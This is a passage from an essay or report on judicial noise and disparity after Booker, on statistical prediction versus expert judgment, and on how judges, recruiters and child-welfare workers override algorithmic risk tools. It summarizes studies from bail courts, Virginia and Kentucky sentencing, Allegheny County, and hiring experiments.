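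Real cases have many more than seven facts, and the extra detail might lead judges to agree more. Clancy and colleagues answered that, according to earlier research, people who make sentencing and parole decisions rarely use more than about five factors. But in its 2004 review of 15 years under the federal guidelines, the U.S. Sentencing Commission accepted that invented cases may exaggerate disagreement. It cited a 1997 study of real sentences in one district, where judges' general harshness explained 2.3 percent of the variance and their different reactions to types of case explained 9 percent. These shares are smaller than the survey's partly because real crimes vary much more than the 16 cards did, so the same disagreement makes up less of the total variance. But the survey understated noise in one respect. Each judge saw each card only once, so the survey couldn't show whether a judge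 would have given the same sentence a week later.

### Judges before and after Booker

Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random. Over hundreds of cases, each judge there receives a similar mix of crimes and offenders, so a lasting difference between two judges' average sentences must come from the judges. This lets researchers measure noise in real sentences.

The binding federal sentencing guidelines of 1987 reduced the differences between judges' sentences. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) estimated that the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17 percent of the average sentence, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to 11 percent, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback found that, in nine cities, the share of variance due to the judge's general harshness fell from 2.32 to 1.24 percent. But the judge's influence increased for robbery and immigration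 offences, and the city's influence on drug trafficking sentences rose from 6.2 to 12.7 percent.

After *Booker* made the guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew again. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked more than 600,000 defendants to their judges. Having a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a defendant's prison sentence before *Booker*, and 5.3 months after *Gall* and a companion decision in 2007. Yang (2014), the version published in the *New York University Law Review*, used almost 400,000 defendants and also found that the disparity doubled. In that version, Yang also found that prosecutors probably contributed, because their decisions to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences seemed to depend on which judge had the case.

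Differences between judges continued to grow. For judges in 30 cities, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) measured how far each judge's sentences were, on average, from the guideline minimum. The mean gap within a city between the highest and lowest judge averages was 18.2 percentage points just after *Booker*, 23.7 after *Gall* and 27.6 in the most recent years.

These studies capture only part of the noise. Two judges can have the same average sentence even if one is harsh on fraud and lenient on drugs and the other is the opposite. The Commission's 2004 review calls the difference in averages "the tip of the iceberg".

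The studies also cannot show whether more discretion reduced the other kind of error, which comes from giving different people the same five-year sentence. Brian Gall's probation counts in the averages as a very low sentence, and the data don't record whether he deserved it. In a 2010 survey of federal judges, 75 percent said that the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3 percent preferred the binding guidelines. Amy Baron-Evans and Kate Stith (2012) also defend the advisory system and argue that discretion has made sentencing racially fairer.

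Judges can also have too little help in using their discretion. Meixner (2026), in *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing*, objects that the 2025 amendments removed all guidance on a defendant's background, such as a traumatic childhood or untreated mental illness. Judges may now give these facts any weight they like, with no common starting point.

### Racial disparity after Booker

In 2010 the Sentencing Commission reported that the gap between black and white defendants' sentences in otherwise similar cases had grown from 5.5 to 23.3 percent after *Booker* and the decisions that followed it. In 2013 it lowered the 23.3 percent figure to 19.5 percent and urged Congress to limit judges' sentencing discretion again.

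Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, argue that the U.S. Sentencing Commission should not have measured racial disparity by comparing defendants with the same recommended sentence, because that recommendation depends partly on what the prosecutor charged. Suppose police arrest a black man and a white man with the same quantity of drugs, and a prosecutor charges only the black man with an offence that carries a five-year minimum. If both judges follow the recommendations, the Commission's method would show no disparity, although the black man would serve much longer.

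Starr and Rehavi instead followed cases from arrest to sentence. Among men arrested for similar offences with similar records, black men's sentences were about 10 percent longer in 2007–2009. Prosecutors' decisions to charge mandatory minimums explained at least half of that gap, and possibly all of it. Starr and Rehavi also looked for a jump in the disparity immediately after *Booker*, which gave judges more freedom, and found none, though they acknowledge that their method cannot detect a slow change. Researchers at the Commission published a reply, *Why Judges Matter at Sentencing* (2013).

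Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, found that racial disparity in sentencing increased after *Booker*. Black defendants received two more months than white defendants after the decision, or about 4 percent of the average sentence. The disparity was larger among judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never sentenced under binding guidelines. The evidence that *Booker* increased noise is still much stronger than the evidence that it increased racial disparity.

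The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023) found that black men received sentences 13.4 percent longer than white men in fiscal years 2017–2021. Among those sent to prison, the gap was 4.7 percent. Most of the disparity came from the choice between prison and probation, as black men were 23.4 percent less likely to receive probation.

Rules can also produce disparity. *Federal Criminal Sentencing* (2023) found that black defendants' sentences from 2006 to 2020 were about 19 months longer on average than white defendants'. Demographic factors and elements of the guidelines accounted for nearly 17 of those months. Most of that disparity might remain even if every judge applied the guidelines identically.

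### Experts and formulas

Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared how accurately experts and formulas predict the same outcomes, such as a patient's relapse or a student's grades. The experts include clinicians and counsellors, and the formulas use recorded data. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found the formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in 6 to 16 percent. In most of the others, the two were about equally accurate. Grove and Meehl, who reviewed 136 comparisons, described formulas as almost invariably equal or superior.

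Formulas predict slightly better than human judgment on average. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports the advantage as 0.12 standard deviations. It is larger in some settings. Kuncel and colleagues found that combining the same information with a formula instead of by human judgment improved predictions of job performance by more than 50 percent.

Noise helps explain why a simple formula can match an expert who knows far more, since the expert's answer may shift with mood, fatigue or the previous case and the formula's does not. That advantage lasts only while everyone uses the same formula, and the critical review of *Noise* faults the book for describing trained models as noiseless.

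### New York bail and the missing outcomes

Judges in New York City decide within minutes whether to release people awaiting trial, and the law there told them to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the city's records to predict that risk. Sunstein summarizes their results in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, on the Blog of the APA. Using the model's predictions could have reduced crime, which here mainly means failing to return to court, by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, it could have reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent with the same amount of crime.

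Any such comparison has a serious problem, because researchers can see whether a released defendant came back to court, but a jailed defendant had no chance to miss it. Suppose a judge jails a man because he says at the hearing that he plans to leave the state. The data include only his age, charge and record, so a model that estimates his risk from released men who match him on these will underestimate it. If the model releases him, the comparison will count a benefit that would not have occurred.

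Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using differences in leniency between judges. In an invented example, two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and simulate jailing the ten with the highest predicted risk. If seven of those ten failed to return, 11 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80. All these outcomes are on record because the lenient judge released all 90.

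This method tests only whether a model chooses better when it jails additional people. It cannot show what would have happened to people whom even the lenient judge jailed. The estimate of 41.9 percent fewer people in jail is less certain because it involves releasing people whose outcomes nobody observed.

Another finding does not have this problem. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to return to court. The judges could see these defendants in person and knew things the model did not, but that did not help them enough. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they treated high-risk defendants accused of minor offenses as low-risk. In related work by two of the researchers, defendants' appearance in their mugshots influenced judges even after controlling for race and other demographic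 characteristics.

Judges may have had aims that the model did not include, such as letting a defendant keep his job. The model then looks better partly because it is judged on fewer goals, a problem researchers call omitted-payoff bias. Someone who thinks a judge should consider the defendant's job can accept the finding about risk and still object to replacing the judge.

Employers don't see how rejected applicants would have performed, whether a model or a recruiter rejected them. A recruiter could wrongly reject former safety officers for years without seeing any sign of the mistake.

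### Holistic ratings and family income

Judgments that agree closely can still share a bias. Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman (2023) linked admissions records from several highly selective American private colleges to tax data and test scores. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were more than twice as likely to attend these colleges as middle-class children with the same scores, and higher admission rates explained about two-thirds of the gap.

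The admissions advantage arose because colleges favoured the children of their alumni, recruited athletes, who tend to come from richer families, and gave weight to non-academic ratings. Admissions readers base these ratings on things like extracurricular activities and leadership, and they gave higher ratings to applicants from private schools with affluent pupils. Only the ratings involve holistic judgment of each file, so such judgment accounts for only part of the advantage.

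The three sources of advantage did not predict success after college, whereas test scores and academic ratings did. Nobody measured what students added to campus life, which a college could also value. Holistic review is supposed to recognize talent that grades miss, but in practice it also rewarded opportunities that wealthy parents can buy. The flagship public universities in the study showed no such advantage for rich applicants.

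### When people do as well

People sometimes predict about as accurately as a statistical model. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, clinicians and a random forest predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves. The clinicians were right 63 percent of the time and the model 67 percent. With about 130 patients, that difference could easily be due to chance. Adding the clinicians' predictions to the model did not improve it, and the more confident clinicians were no more accurate.

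Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) compared human predictions with those of COMPAS, the tool used to assess Eric Loomis. They recruited people online and asked each of them to predict whether 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a short description of each defendant that listed seven facts, such as age, charge and earlier offences. Individual participants were right about 62 percent of the time. Majority votes of 20 participants were right 67 percent of the time, slightly above the 65 percent that COMPAS achieved. A formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

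Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether they were right. When Lin's team removed that feedback, people did worse and the formulas clearly beat them. The formulas also did better than people when both had a fuller list of risk factors, because people gained less from the extra information.

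The later experiments are closer to a courtroom, where a judge reads a long file and may not learn for years, if ever, that a defendant reoffended. Dressel and Farid's result still matters for the choice of tool, because courts have little reason to accept a secret formula when two known facts predict about as well.

Sunstein considers human judgment more promising when a person has local knowledge about the case that no data contains. The job applicant's letter provides that kind of knowledge. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) write in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that *Noise* also recognizes cases in which people do better than algorithms. They add that people tend to forgive human mistakes more readily than a machine's, so people may still prefer human judgment despite evidence that the human errs more often.

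### The objection that justice cannot be mechanical

Kate Stith, a law professor at Yale, and José Cabranes, a federal appeals judge, attacked the binding sentencing guidelines in *Fear of Judging* (1998). They doubted that sentences had been as inconsistent as reformers claimed, partly because so much of the evidence came from invented cases. Their deeper objection, which didn't depend on the quality of that evidence, was that sentencing is a moral judgment of one person by another and has to respond to complexities that no table can anticipate. On this view, a judge who only calculates a sentence isn't making that judgment, even if the results are consistent.

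Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept in *Noise* that people want to be treated as individuals and that some rules are too crude. But they argue that these are objections to particular ways of reducing noise, not to reducing noise itself. For example, judges can follow a guideline but depart from it if they give reasons, or several people can judge a case independently and average their answers.

Averaging the decisions of several judges reduces noise while preserving human judgment, since each judge can still read the whole file and consider anything in it. If a court drew three judges at random from a pool like the one in the first example and averaged their sentences, the noise variance would fall from 8.67 to 8.67 / 3 = 2.89. The bias of one year would remain, so the total error would be 3.89, slightly less than that of the rule that always gives six years. Federal judges in Chicago and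 Brooklyn tried something similar with sentencing councils, in which colleagues discussed a case before one of them passed sentence.

Sentencing by a panel can preserve the attention to the individual that Stith and Cabranes defend, because a panel is able to consider an offender as closely as a single judge. It doesn't satisfy people who think one identifiable person must take responsibility for the sentence. But they have to explain to an offender sentenced to nine years why it is acceptable that the judge in the next courtroom would have given him two.

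## What happens when people can override an algorithm

Few organizations leave a decision entirely to a formula or a panel of judges. More often they give one person a model's recommendation and the authority to override it. Comparing people alone with formulas alone does not show how the two perform together. A reviewer might correct only the model's mistakes, or she might override decisions it got right.

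### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 800 right, and a reviewer overrides 100 of the 1,000. Because there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one. If she picks the 100 cases at random, she will create about 80 errors and correct about 20.

| Share of overrides that are right | Errors corrected | Errors added | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
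|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent (random choice) | 20 | 80 | 740 |
| 40 percent | 40 | 60 | 780 |
| 50 percent | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 60 percent | 60 | 40 | 820 |

If a reviewer makes n overrides and a share p of them are right, the number of right decisions changes by n(2p − 1), which is positive only when p is more than one half. Suppose the model is wrong 20 percent of the time and the reviewer's overrides are right 40 percent of the time. She is twice as good as chance at spotting the model's errors, but her overrides still reduce the number of right decisions.

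The calculation assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose instead that all 100 overrides turn rejections into interviews, and that rejecting a good applicant is c times as costly as interviewing an unsuitable one. The overrides then help if pc is greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (1 + c).

When c is 2, the threshold falls to one third, so the reviewer who is right 40 percent of the time does some good. But an employer who thinks wrongful rejections are twice as bad as wrongful invitations could also invite more people by lowering the model's cut-off, without using a reviewer. Letting a reviewer override the model is worthwhile only if the reviewer chooses the extra people better than a lower cut-off would.

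### Where good and bad overrides come from

A reviewer can improve on a model's decisions by overriding some of them if she has private information, or relevant facts that the model lacks. The more reliable the model is, the stronger those facts must be. If the model is right in 80 percent of cases, the odds that it is wrong in any one case are 1 to 4, so a new fact justifies an override only if it turns up more than four times as often when the model is wrong as when it is right.

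Less evidence is enough to justify an override in a borderline case such as the rejected coffeehouse applicant's. In the invented figures, 16 of the 43 similar recruits who stayed had once held a job for several years, compared with 4 of the 57 who left. That history is about five times as common among those who stayed, and it changes the odds that she would stay from 43:57 to 16:4. A recruiter who read her letter would be right to override the model.

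The Intercept (2020) reports that Kentucky's risk tool for bail decisions treated defendants without a permanent address as unlikely to return to court. A manager at the Bail Project, a charity that pays people's bail, said that her homeless clients did return, with the charity's help. A judge who knew that a defendant had such help would have a good reason to override the tool. If the judge overrode it only because the defendant seemed sincere, that would also be using information the tool lacks, but the information might not predict anything.

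One way reviewers can fail is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 by having students monitor the instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that experts are susceptible too, that the problem is worst when people have several tasks at once, and that simple practice does not fix it.

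The opposite failure is to override too readily and for poor or shifting reasons. Sunstein and Gaffe list motives for rejecting an algorithm's advice that have little to do with the case at hand, such as a wish to stay in control and a belief that experts have unique knowledge. An organization whose reviewer never overrides still gets the model's 800 right decisions, at the added cost of her salary, but bad overrides reduce that number.

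### Managers and judges who did worse than the recommendation

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses data from 15 firms that hired for the same low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. As at the coffeehouse chain, the main worry was that workers would soon leave, and half left within 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, based on which answers had been associated with good performance in the past. Managers saw the rating and interviewed applicants themselves, and they were free to ignore the rating.

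The test itself helped. The firms adopted it at different times in different places, and workers hired with it stayed about 25 percent longer. Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers improved on the ratings when they departed from them. They modelled a manager's satisfaction with a hire as

U = (1 − k)a + kb,

where a is the worker's value to the firm, b is anything else that appeals to the manager, and k, between 0 and 1, measures how much b sways the choice. A manager with k at 0 would pass over a green applicant only because of good private information, so managers who did this more often should have ended up with better workers. If they ended up with worse ones, bias or mistaken beliefs must have been at work.

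To compare managers, the researchers counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one but not the higher-rated one. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. Hiring the yellow over the three remaining greens makes three exceptions. Hiring both reds and one yellow would have made 19, so the manager's rate is 3/19, or 16 percent. The average rate in the data was 22 percent.

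Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers who left about 6 percent sooner, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Green applicants who were passed over and then hired a month or more later stayed about 14 percent longer than the reds chosen ahead of them. The managers did not seem to be giving up length of service for better work, since more exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour at the firms that measured it.

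The study was not an experiment, and its records show who was hired but not who turned down an offer. A manager who hired a yellow because every green had declined would therefore look as if he had ignored the test. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at groups with enough greens to fill every job, which makes this explanation less likely. They also warn that managers' judgment may be worth more in skilled jobs, or where the manager works with the people he hires.

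Later evidence suggests that recruiters may do better when a machine gathers more information for them. In a 2025 field experiment, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an AI voice interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between them. Recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a language test. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12 percent more offers than those interviewed by humans and were 17 percent more likely to be in the job a month later. The experiment did not compare the recruiters' decisions with those of a fixed rule, so it does not show that their discretion improved hiring.

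*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A points-based tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended detaining anyone with the highest score for new arrests. The judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

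A judge might override the tool simply because she wants to jail fewer people, which is a difference in values rather than a mistake. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 130 of them miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 800 with the lowest scores would have produced 110 such failures, her choices led to 20 more failures than the tool's would have, raising the failure rate by 2.5 percentage points.

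As in the New York bail study, no one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. To estimate this, the researchers looked at judges who released nearly everyone below a given score. Because defendants were assigned to judges at random, the failure rate among these judges' defendants below that score approximates the rate for all defendants below it.

At the judges' own release rates, their failure rate was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher than the tool's would have been. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and 69 percent did worse than choosing whom to release at random. The failure rate was 15.9 percent among the people released, but would have been an estimated 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone. So the defendants they jailed were, on average, less likely to fail than those they released.

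The other 10 percent of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar scores and records, so they apparently made better use of information that the tool did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people after handling the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Experience on the bench made no detectable difference, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

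Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) report the same shares in the published version. The result is strong evidence against unrestricted overrides in a court like this one, where a judge usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings lasted under five minutes, and judges seldom questioned the defendant. In Harris County, a magistrate learned only at the hearing why a man had missed court. A judge in the mid-Atlantic city would probably have heard such an explanation after deciding, if at all.

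### Overrides that serve another goal

All of these studies count an override as wrong if it makes the predicted outcome worse, but sentencing judges may legitimately pursue other outcomes too. Virginia began giving its judges risk scores for nonviolent felony offenders in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to jail or prison. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

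The scores influenced judges, but judges still jailed or imprisoned more than half of the people recommended for alternatives to incarceration. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

One reason judges overrode the risk scores was age. Young people reoffend more, so they score higher, but judges have long given them lighter sentences because they consider them less blameworthy. The use of risk scores raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. When overrides are judged by prediction errors, sparing a 20-year-old with a high score usually counts as a bad override. But a judge who thinks a 20-year-old deserves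 less punishment for the same crime has not made an error, because the score was never designed to measure what someone deserves.

The published version of Stevenson and Doleac (2024) took a more favourable view of the recommendations, finding that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Discretion therefore protected young people from longer sentences but led to more imprisonment overall. Whether that was justified depends on the purposes of punishment, and a better model would not answer that question. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could not defend their overrides by appealing to those purposes, because the law there let them consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime.

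Judges may also have a private interest in the recommendation. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only authorize longer sentences, yet sentences for these offenders fell after the state adopted it, possibly because a low score protected a lenient judge from blame if the offender committed another crime.

Kentucky provides a cleaner test of that idea. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. Bail judges already received each defendant's risk level, so only the advice was new. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the advice made judges 30 to 40 percent more likely to release borderline defendants without money bail. The estimate accounts for judges who had not looked at risk levels before the law required it. If judges had cared only about the prediction, the advice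 should have changed nothing. Albright suggests that it mattered because a judge who follows an official recommendation can share the blame if a defendant is arrested again.

Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and failure rates barely changed. A judge who follows a recommendation may therefore have considered the case and agreed with it, or may only be protecting her career.

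### The same score and different treatment by race

Discretion can also lead judges to treat people with the same score differently. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2024) compared black and white defendants who received the same new recommendation. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. If every judge had followed the recommendations, black defendants would still have been 3.3 points less likely to be released without money bail, because their average scores were higher. In practice the gap was 9.3 points.

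Albright's analysis suggests that the racial difference in how Kentucky judges responded to an algorithm's advice came mostly from differences between judges. When she allowed each judge to respond to the advice in his or her own way, three quarters of the racial difference disappeared, and the rest was no longer statistically significant. Judges in counties with more black defendants followed the lenient advice less for all defendants. A judge with 10 percentage points more black defendants than another responded about 4 points less. The Intercept quotes a different explanation of a 2019 finding about Kentucky from the economist Megan Stevenson, who said that judges took a "moderate" label as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for black ones, which implies that individual judges applied a double standard.

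A court that examined each judge separately might therefore find little discrimination, even though the state as a whole treated black defendants worse. A rule would have prevented the extra disparity, and training that made the judges' decisions more alike might have done so too. The evidence on this point comes from an earlier draft of the study, since the 2025 version has no separate section on race. Virginia's results partly fit that evidence. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide effect of risk scores on racial disparity in sentencing, but disparity did increase in the courts that relied on the scores most, partly because judges there sentenced black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

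### Where discretion improved decisions

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. Since 2016 a model has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Workers can override the score, but at the highest scores they need a supervisor's approval.

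For a time, a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores. Workers did not know which scores were faulty, yet they were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, the opposite of what automation bias would produce. They had the caller's account and the family's records, which apparently made a mistaken score look odd.

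Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions in the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They calculated that the model alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity between the investigation rates of black and white children, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they thought the tool got wrong. The 20 percent figure comes from simulating a policy of following every score, which the county never had. The results for accuracy were more mixed than those for disparity.

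A randomized trial gives stronger evidence, though it tests a slightly different question. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills (2022) worked with teams in Colorado that discuss reports of child maltreatment. The teams could see a risk score for a random selection of reports. Children in those reports later had about 30 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries than children in the other reports, and the gap between black and white children's contact with the authorities narrowed. The teams got better at identifying children in danger, and they did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that, with the score already summarizing the known risk factors, they spent more of the discussion on the details of the allegation. A 2025 version, *Better Together?*, supports the same conclusion.

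The trial compared teams with a score and teams without one, so it shows that a model can help people make decisions. To show that people improve on the model, researchers have to compare people's decisions with the model's. A trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, made both comparisons. It used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that adds up points for nine risk factors. The judge received the tool's report in a random half of about 1,900 cases and chose between cash bail and release on a signature, which requires no deposit.

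In preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, though it may have made them more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) also compared the judge with the score alone. A decision counted as right if it imposed cash bail on someone who would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime, or released on a signature someone who would have done neither. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The score alone was less accurate than the judge, as was a large language model tested in the same study.

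This result and the findings from the mid-Atlantic city could both hold in the same court, although they seem to conflict, because the two comparisons differ. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they measured only how well judges ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County trial tested the tool's actual recommendations, including its cut-off for recommending cash bail. The earlier analysis had suggested that this cut-off was too low unless missed court dates and new crimes were very harmful. So the judge may have done better mainly by being less severe, and the county might have achieved some of the same gain by raising the cut-off.

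*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that tools of this kind have so far changed judges' pretrial rulings and sentences only a little, if at all. It also finds that researchers know little about how judges differ in their responses to them. The scores in these studies are simple by present standards, and better scores would leave fewer errors for judges to catch.

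### When reviewers hardly ever disagree

Some officials who can override an algorithm almost never do. From 2014, Poland's job centres used a 24-item computerized questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the lowest profile could get very little. Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to a 2015 report by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. At that rate, clerks could have corrected every mistake only if the questionnaire misjudged no more than one person in 170.

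The clerks who interviewed unemployed people in Poland had little time for each interview, worried about having to justify an override to their superiors, and often trusted the computer to be objective. They had some influence earlier in the process, because they asked the questions and chose the recorded answer from a fixed list. But that discretion left no trace that an unemployed person could challenge. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government scrapped the system the following year.

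Officials may keep agreeing with a tool after its advice changes. Albright describes research by David Hausman on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose risk tool for detained immigrants stopped recommending release in 2017. The agency's release rate fell by half. The tool's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the end of release recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

People who review an AI's recommendations may adopt its bias instead of correcting it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations. The candidates had equally good CVs, with names and affiliations that suggested they were white, black, Hispanic or Asian. Participants who had no AI advice, or advice without a racial preference, chose all groups at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one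 group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90 percent of cases.

Some of these participants followed biased advice even though they thought poorly of it. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common racial stereotypes about the job. The choices had no consequences for anyone, and a recruiter who has to work with the person she hires might be more careful. Still, the participants judged fairly on their own, but their review of the advice, which was supposed to catch the bias, passed it on. An employer who checks a recruiter's fairness without the software therefore learns little about how fairly she will choose when she uses it.

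### When discretion helped

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. This shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations and came mainly from tasks that required a decision. The combination usually did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person usually made results worse when the AI was better.

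In one of the experiments, people identifying bird species in photographs were right 81 percent of the time, an AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Apparently people can tell when the AI is wrong only if they are good at the task themselves. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so an ordinary reviewer would probably lower the best system's accuracy on more tasks today.

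In the field studies, people needed extra information to improve on the algorithm, but having it was not enough. Allegheny's workers knew what the caller had said, and Colorado's teams could discuss an allegation. The hiring managers also had private information, from their interviews, but did worse with it. What they learned in an interview may do little to predict whether someone will stay in a call centre job, whereas a caller's description of an injury is clearly relevant to whether a child is in danger. Similarly, the stronger judges in the mid-Atlantic city differed from their colleagues by paying attention to circumstances that affect whether a person returns to court.

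Reviewers also need time to look at a case and must be able to disagree without fearing for their position, which the Polish clerks could not do. Learning how past decisions turned out might help too. A lack of such feedback would explain why the hiring managers, who generally did not supervise the people they hired, never corrected their habits. But no one has tested that explanation in these settings, and child-protection workers do not get reliable feedback either. Researchers did not randomly vary time, information or protection from blame in any of the field studies, so the evidence for these conditions comes from comparing places that differ in many other ways.

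An employer can partly check its own reviewers. If the coffeehouse chain let a recruiter invite applicants who scored under 0.5, it could see whether more than half of those it hired were still there after 90 days. It could not check her decisions to turn away high scorers. It would also need many overrides to learn anything about her. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge on average, but their estimates for most individual judges were still too imprecise to tell with confidence who was good at overriding the tool.

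## Whether a machine can give individualized consideration

A recruiter who reads the job applicant's letter can improve on the model because the letter contains a fact that the model lacks. A better machine might take that fact into account too. Whether it would then give her individualized consideration depends on the sense in which a law uses the term.

A machine could in principle meet the facts and weight senses of individualized consideration, because neither requires a person, but it can't meet the human sense. People often confuse these demands. *Observing the effects of automating the judicial system with behavioral equivalence* questions the common assumption that an AI system might reasonably replace judges if it reached the same decisions and justified them in the same way. Someone who thinks a person must take responsibility for a criminal sentence can object to the replacement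 even if every sentence stays the same. That objection concerns the absence of a human judge and doesn't show that the system neglected anyone's circumstances.

### The reference-class problem

Adding facts is the obvious way to make a score more individual, but the score is still a rate for a group. In the invented figures, the applicant's score rose from 0.43 to 0.80 once the chain counted her long spell in one job. The 0.80 is the rate for a smaller group, and she belongs to other groups as well. For example, she might live more than an hour from the coffeehouse, as 25 of the 100 past recruits with her answers did.

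| Past recruits with her answers | Number | Stayed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 43 | 0.43 |
| Had held a job for several years | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Lived more than an hour away | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

All four rates are correct. Her work history suggests that she will stay, but her journey suggests that she won't. The last group resembles her most, but it has only two members, one of whom stayed, and that is compatible with almost any underlying rate. If the chain also requires experience as a safety officer, the group is empty.

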